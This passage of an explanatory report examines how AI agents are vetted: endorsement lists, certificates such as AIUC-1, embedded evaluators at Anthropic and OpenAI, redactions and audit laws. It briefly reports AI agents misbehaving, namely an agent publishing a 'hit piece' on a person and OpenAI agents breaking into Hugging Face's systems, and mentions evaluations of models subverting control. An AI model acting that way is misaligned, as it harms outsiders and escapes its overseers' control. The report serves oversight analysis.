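Members have a reason to vouch carefully, because they have to deal with poor submissions from anyone they approve. If another project copies the list, its members deal with the poor submissions sent there, and the person who vouched is unaffected. The copied approval may mean only that someone once wrote a polite introduction. If five projects copy it, the contributor appears to have five endorsements but still has only one. A mistaken or spiteful denouncement could spread in the same way.

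A registry of AI agents could copy Vouch's rule that only a few known people may endorse, but it would have more trouble copying Vouch's easy admission of strangers. A software project can let strangers in because its members read each change before accepting it and can denounce someone after one bad submission, whereas a buyer of AI agents seldom gets such an early warning.

Vouch also controls access to only one place, so it could have kept the agent that targeted Scott Shambaugh from submitting code but not from publishing its "hit piece" elsewhere.

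### Vetting the tools that agents use

An agent that is safe by itself can become unsafe if it uses a badly built tool. Jin and colleagues used AI models to sort 377 problem reports from 75 projects that connect agents to blockchains. Missing security controls were the most common problem, appearing in 118 reports. For example, one tool let an agent run any command on a computer, and another wrote secret access keys into its logs. These reports described weaknesses that had not necessarily been used in attacks. Projects gave a substantive response to only about 55% of reports across all types of problem.

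A marketplace could vet such tools and mark the ones that pass. Researchers could then scan the tools and judge the mark as Edelman judged website seals, by comparing how often sound and faulty tools carried it. This should be easier than judging agents, because many of these faults are visible in the code and can be found without hundreds of trials. The comparison would have to account for differences between the two groups, such as complexity, since complicated tools may have more faults. It would also have to use the version that the marketplace had checked.

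Ethereum's *ERC-8126* is a draft standard for similar checks on agents registered under ERC-8004. Specialist verifiers would examine an agent's code, web application and wallet, among other things, and give it a risk score from 0 to 100. Only the holder of the agent's wallet could see the detailed results. Posting a verdict to the Validation Registry would be optional, so a provider might be able to keep a bad one private.

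## Certificates, outside evaluators and audit laws for AI

ERC-8004's registry for outside checks has not launched, but a provider of AI agents can already buy a certificate from a specialist company. Two leading AI developers have also agreed to let outside evaluators work in their offices. Contracts determine who picks these certifiers and evaluators, who pays them, what they may see and publish, and what they lose if they are wrong. Some US states have also passed laws on AI audits.

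### What an AIUC-1 certificate covers

In 2025 the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed start-up, launched AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. Zeltser describes the certification process in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. The provider chooses an audit firm, which collects evidence on more than 50 requirements and writes a report. AIUC runs the technical tests itself and issues the certificate. The audit is annual, and AIUC retests the agent every quarter.

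Schellman (2026), the first firm authorized to do these audits, says certification involves thousands of adversarial scenarios, or deliberate attempts to make the agent misbehave. These attacks are not a sample of ordinary contracts, so an agent could resist all of them and still delete a customer's files after misreading a routine request. If the scenarios did resemble real contracts, thousands would be enough to expose most agents that fail in 1 contract in 1,000.

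AIUC-1 also lets the provider decide which product to submit, and with which tools and data, because it does not define "AI agent". A company that sells five agents could submit only the safest. Cloud Security Alliance (2026), which keeps a public registry of companies' security practices, now lets certificate holders add an AIUC-1 "trustmark" to their entries. A buyer who sees the mark next to a company's name might assume it covers everything the company sells.

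Zeltser advises buyers to check which versions of the agent and its underlying model the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. If a provider changes the model every month, a quarterly test covers one version in three. He also warns that a provider can meet some of the requirements on safety and effects on society with documents alone. An unsafe provider can write a safety policy as easily as a safe provider can, so those requirements do little to tell them apart.

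### Who accredits the auditors

AIUC accredits its own auditors, according to Zeltser. The auditors' publicity can suggest otherwise, because several also hold accreditations from independent bodies. Schellman mentions in its announcement that it is accredited by ANAB, a US accreditation board, but that accreditation is for ISO 42001, an international standard for how companies manage AI. BSI, which audits companies' policies and controls for AIUC-1, advertises accreditation from three bodies, also for ISO 42001. Sensiba, another audit firm, has what it calls provisional accreditation for AIUC-1 itself. The Cloud Security Alliance contributed to AIUC-1 and lists certificate holders, but does not say it accredits anyone.

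This matters because providers choose their auditors and may prefer a lenient one. An outside accreditor could expel a lenient firm without losing income from certificates, but AIUC would be disciplining a firm that helps bring it customers.

### Whether insurance keeps AIUC honest

AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. Zeltser cites Zack Korman, who argues that this creates conflicts of interest at every step, and compares the arrangement to credit ratings paid for by bond issuers. AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, because they would lose money if a certified agent failed.

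The reply is partly convincing, but its strength depends on how much of each loss AIUC pays. In the AI market example, an unsafe agent causes expected losses of 90,000 over the 1,000 contracts that one certificate covers, and its provider could pay a bribe of up to 80,000 for a false certificate. Suppose an honest customer brings AIUC a profit of 20,000 from the certificate and the insurance together, before any claims.

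| Share of losses AIUC bears | Expected cost of certifying an unsafe agent | Outweighs a profit of 20,000? | Outweighs a bribe of 80,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90,000 | Yes | Yes |
| 50% | 45,000 | Yes | No |
| 10% | 9,000 | No | No |

AIUC would need to bear at least 22% of the losses for the insurance alone to stop it from certifying an agent it knew to be unsafe, and 89% to make it refuse the largest bribe. Usually it would only suspect that an agent was unsafe. If it thought the chance was even, it would need to bear 44% of the losses for turning the customer away to make financial sense. Its reputation would add to these incentives, as with any certifier.

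An insurance seller can end up bearing only a small share of a loss in several ways. It may pass most of the risk to other insurers and keep a commission. A policy may cap the payout, so that a limit of 3,000 on a loss of 9,000 leaves the insurer with a third. A provider may get the certificate without buying the insurance, in which case AIUC risks only its reputation if the agent fails. People who never hired the agent may also be unable to claim. A buyer should therefore ask AIUC whether the agent is insured and what share of a claim AIUC would pay from its own funds.

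An insurer with doubts about an agent can also raise the premium instead of refusing the certificate. With full cover, a fair premium for an unsafe agent would be 90 per contract. Its provider, selling at 100 with costs of 20, would lose 10 on each contract and leave the market. But if the policy covers only half of each loss, the fair premium is 45 and the provider still earns 35. The insurer breaks even, while a buyer who trusts the certificate pays 100 for an agent worth 55, counting the compensation. The buyer would learn more from the premium than from the certificate.

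### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside evaluators have tested AI developers' models for years, usually remotely. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note that these evaluators often get limited access and information, and little time. An EU code of practice calls for "appropriate" access but does not define the term. An embedded evaluator works inside the company and can also watch training and talk to staff. The evaluator's findings concern the developer's models and practices, so they can help a buyer judge the model an agent runs on, but not the tools and permissions that another provider has added.

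The nonprofit METR has the widest access so far. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like" access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, the team has six members, who use company laptops and office space.

Other evaluators at Anthropic have weaker rights than METR. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes three tiers, with METR alone at the top. Organizations in the middle tier receive more information than those at the bottom and can publish without Anthropic's permission. Those at the bottom, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need permission to publish. A buyer who reads only that "an independent evaluator reviewed the model" cannot tell which terms applied.

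A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as evaluators. Apollo Research will investigate whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the methods meant to align and control them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* announces a six-week assessment of how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour.

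The table compares the terms for three of these teams.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it may see | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams see, except customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents |
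| Access to staff | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague | Staff approved by OpenAI; it must hear of approaches from others before any substantive talk | Researchers approved by OpenAI |
| What the company can keep out of the report | Information in narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results on models used only inside OpenAI |
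| What the evaluator may say about the limits | Whether it thinks the redactions were justified | How redactions affect its conclusions | Which requests OpenAI refused, and how restrictions affected its conclusions |

The ban on publishing Transluce's results about internal models matters less to buyers than to the public, since buyers use released models. But unreleased models can also cause harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Transluce's full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can act on them even if outsiders can't read them.

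### Who pays the embedded evaluators

In every case, the company being examined decides who gets access. Money matters less than it does for most certifiers. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR is funded by donations and accepts no pay from AI companies, though they give it access and tokens, which it also uses for its own research. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, so it could keep operating without any one company's tokens. Transluce takes no payment for its pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing costs.

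Accenture is an exception. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm to embed evaluators. Anthropic itself says that pooled or government funding would be better. Pooled funding would resemble the central fund that paid auditors in Gujarat. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Accenture is too large to depend on one client's fees, but it also makes money by helping firms adopt AI, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with AI developers.

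The arrangement seems to conflict with Anthropic's own conditions for evaluators. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* lists these conditions, which include holding no shares in the company and not depending on it financially.

Goodfire's staff, by contrast, will inspect the inside of OpenAI's models during training to find faults, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will act on the findings. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi says he thinks this looks much like contracting, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The work may well make the models safer, but a buyer should not count it as an independent evaluation.

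An unpaid evaluator can still lose by being harsh, because a company can decline to invite it back. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, so an evaluator that studies those models could be hurt more by losing one company's invitation than by losing a fee. An evaluator also loses donors and credibility if it is too lenient. Transluce's published terms mention no financial penalty for a wrong conclusion, so it mainly risks its reputation. That risk protects outsiders only if they eventually find out that the evaluator was wrong.

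### What the critics of OpenAI's terms say

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access". Transluce says its own access is not comparable. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, says that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem able to interview staff. She argues that conversations with staff matter because evaluators learn from them what they have missed.

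According to thezvi, Apollo Research also may not publish what OpenAI staff tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. This guards against publishing rumours, but it also gives OpenAI some control over findings that rest mainly on what staff said. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

METR's first assessment covers one large training run at OpenAI, which is narrower than the survey METR had proposed. METR can set its own priorities within that run. thezvi says that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments.

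Some critics have interests of their own. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently dismissed say the structure makes it easy for the company to hide what it wants. They know the company from the inside, but they may resent it. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) makes a similar case and discloses that the magazine's parent organization has sued OpenAI. But the restrictions are not in doubt, because the evaluators have published most of them.

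OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that evaluators can ask to meet other staff, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Its caution about secrets has some basis, since METR says attackers stole one of its access keys and probed its public systems earlier in 2026, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

Evaluators are also short of time, which more access would not solve. After the Hugging Face break-in, two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit had six days at OpenAI to investigate, according to Mother Jones. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, and one of the investigators said the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. An evaluator that relies on AI agents for its checks has to work out whether it can trust them, which is the same problem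 faced by the buyer it is trying to help.

### What a redacted report can tell a reader

METR has published at least one finding that its host might have preferred to avoid. In August 2026, Anthropic released a report on the risks from its models, including a section on using AI to automate AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. KSL quotes METR's judgement that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

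This is evidence that an evaluator can contradict the company that gives it access. But it is only one case, and the finding may not have hurt Anthropic much. It was awkward because Anthropic's chief executive had just called for slower progress, but the company was also about to sell shares to the public, and some investors may have liked the news.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Readers cannot check that evidence, and Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that this makes METR's work harder to verify.

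Anthropic could redact any non-public information from those reviews, but the terms for METR's new embedded team limit redactions to a few categories. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR needed the participating companies' approval to disclose any non-public information. The terms at Anthropic have therefore moved in METR's favour within a year.

An evaluator's right to say that something is missing from its report helps readers judge whether a model is safe. Suppose half of all models are safe, and an evaluator finds a serious problem in 60% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it can publish everything, a clean report raises the chance that a model is safe to 69%, and a report of a problem lowers it to 14%. If the company can secretly delete bad findings, every report looks clean and the chance stays at 50%.

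Now suppose the company still deletes every bad finding, but the evaluator can say that the company has redacted something. The company also redacts harmless trade secrets from half of the clean reports. A report with no redactions again means a 69% chance that the model is safe, while a redacted one means 41%. That is much higher than 14% because some of the redacted reports are clean ones with only trade secrets removed. An evaluator that can also say whether a redaction affected its conclusions, as METR can, makes it much easier to tell the harmless redactions from the others.

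### A voluntary accord and the first audit laws

The embedded evaluations partly fulfil a pledge that companies made to the US government in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI among the signers. The accord is voluntary, and companies can interpret it in very different ways. Anthropic mentions it when announcing METR's wide access, while OpenAI says its much narrower pilots support the same commitments, in a post quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

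A company that dislikes a voluntary evaluation can let it end and not arrange another, but a law can remove that option. In July 2026, Illinois adopted an AI audit requirement. California followed in September with two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, and Virginia has chosen to study the subject.

Gujarat's long-standing audit rule suggests that requiring audits does little by itself. An AI audit law could fail in the same way if developers can pick their auditors and nobody checks the reports. A legal requirement would at least prevent the problem with TRUSTe's seal, which bad sites were more eager to get than good ones.

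### The dispute over licensed private verifiers

A state can license private firms to test AI systems instead of testing them itself. Supporters have a reasonable case for this. Few state agencies employ people who can test an advanced AI model, and private firms can pay more to hire them. Firms can also update their tests faster than a legislature can change a law, and competition may lead them to find cheaper methods.

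A licence also gives a verifier more to lose. In the AI example, if a false verdict is certain to be detected, about seven future certificates at a fee of 30,000 outweigh a bribe of 80,000. If the state instead detects one false verdict in ten and then withdraws the licence, a verifier would refuse the bribe only if it expected to sell at least 67 more certificates. A verifier that expected to sell 20 would take the bribe, which is a reason to license a few large verifiers instead of many small ones.

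Audit firms have the most obvious interest in the idea, because a legal duty brings them customers. Sensiba, for example, earns money by auditing for AIUC-1 and calls it the most technically grounded certification available for AI agents. Anthropic and Accenture are putting large sums into private evaluation and would benefit if it became the normal method. Nonprofits that support wider access for researchers, such as Transluce, could also do some of the work. These supporters have less reason than others to discuss lenient verifiers, though that doesn't make their arguments wrong.

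The main objection is that verifiers will compete by being lenient. Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive who has built security products, offers some evidence from SOC 2, a widely used report on how service companies protect data. A professional body of accountants governs SOC 2, but auditors compete for repeat business, and he says promises of "fast and easy" reports have threatened its credibility. This suggests that outside oversight of auditors does not by itself prevent leniency. Zeltser still advises buyers to treat an AIUC-1 report as useful evidence.

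A licence could even make the problem worse by making verifiers look interchangeable. Suppose three licensed verifiers each pass 90% of safe agents, but pass 10%, 25% and 60% of unsafe agents respectively. If buyers knew these figures, safe providers would go to the strictest verifier and buyers would ignore the most lenient. If buyers instead treat all three alike, unsafe providers will all go to the most lenient. Assuming equal numbers of safe and unsafe agents, an approved agent is then only 1.5 times as likely to be safe as unsafe. If the state withdrew that verifier's licence, unsafe providers would move to the one that passes 25%, and the figure would rise to 3.6.

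The state would first have to identify the lenient verifier. If equal numbers of safe and unsafe agents apply, and safe providers divide evenly among the three verifiers, two-thirds of the agents that the lenient one approves are unsafe. Running 299 trials on each of five of these agents would expose about three unsafe ones and cost at most about 90,000, a modest expense for a regulator. For agents that fail in only 1 contract in 10,000, the same check would cost about 9 million, and a lenient verifier might keep its licence for years.

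The objection is therefore strongest where failures are rare and buyers know only that a verifier is licensed. The state could weaken it by assigning verifiers at random, as Gujarat's trial did with auditors, or by publishing how often each verifier's approved agents later fail. Random assignment would average the three verifiers in this example, giving a figure of about 2.8, which is better than letting providers choose but worse than finding and removing the lenient verifier.

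### Whether endorsed systems fail less often

The new assessments at OpenAI are too recent to show whether an endorsement predicts later failures. Transluce planned to start only in early December 2026, and Apollo Research's four-month pilot was announced in mid-November. METR's finding about Anthropic doesn't answer this question either, because it compares the company's public report with its internal evidence. AIUC-1 is a little older, but Schellman became its first authorized auditor only in February 2026, so even a complete record of agents audited under it would cover less than a year.

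Such a record could become informative quickly if failures were visible. Suppose 100 certified agents and 100 uncertified ones each complete 1,000 contracts, and that 10% of the first group and 50% of the second are unsafe. If each unsafe agent fails about ten times and safe agents almost never fail, the certified group would cause about 100 failures and the uncertified group about 500. Even if only one failure in ten were traced to its agent, the record would show about 10 against 50, a difference too large to be explained by chance. A researcher would still have to allow for differences in the work, because companies may seek certificates mainly for agents with risky jobs.

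AIUC's insurance claims could supply part of this evidence. If AIUC insures only agents it has certified, it cannot compare them with uncertified ones. It could still compare claims on agents that different firms audited, which might expose a lenient auditor. It could also check whether agents that barely passed its tests lead to more claims than those that passed easily. If they do not, the tests probably measure little that matters to buyers.

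There are too few leading AI developers for counting failures to work. A better method would be to check, for each serious incident, whether an evaluator had examined the system beforehand and what the evaluator reported. There are already incidents to study this way. ITPro reports that California's attorney general, who is suing OpenAI, has alleged 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, including the break-in at Hugging Face. Investigators could learn from them only if someone outside the company could read the evaluators' earlier reports unredacted.
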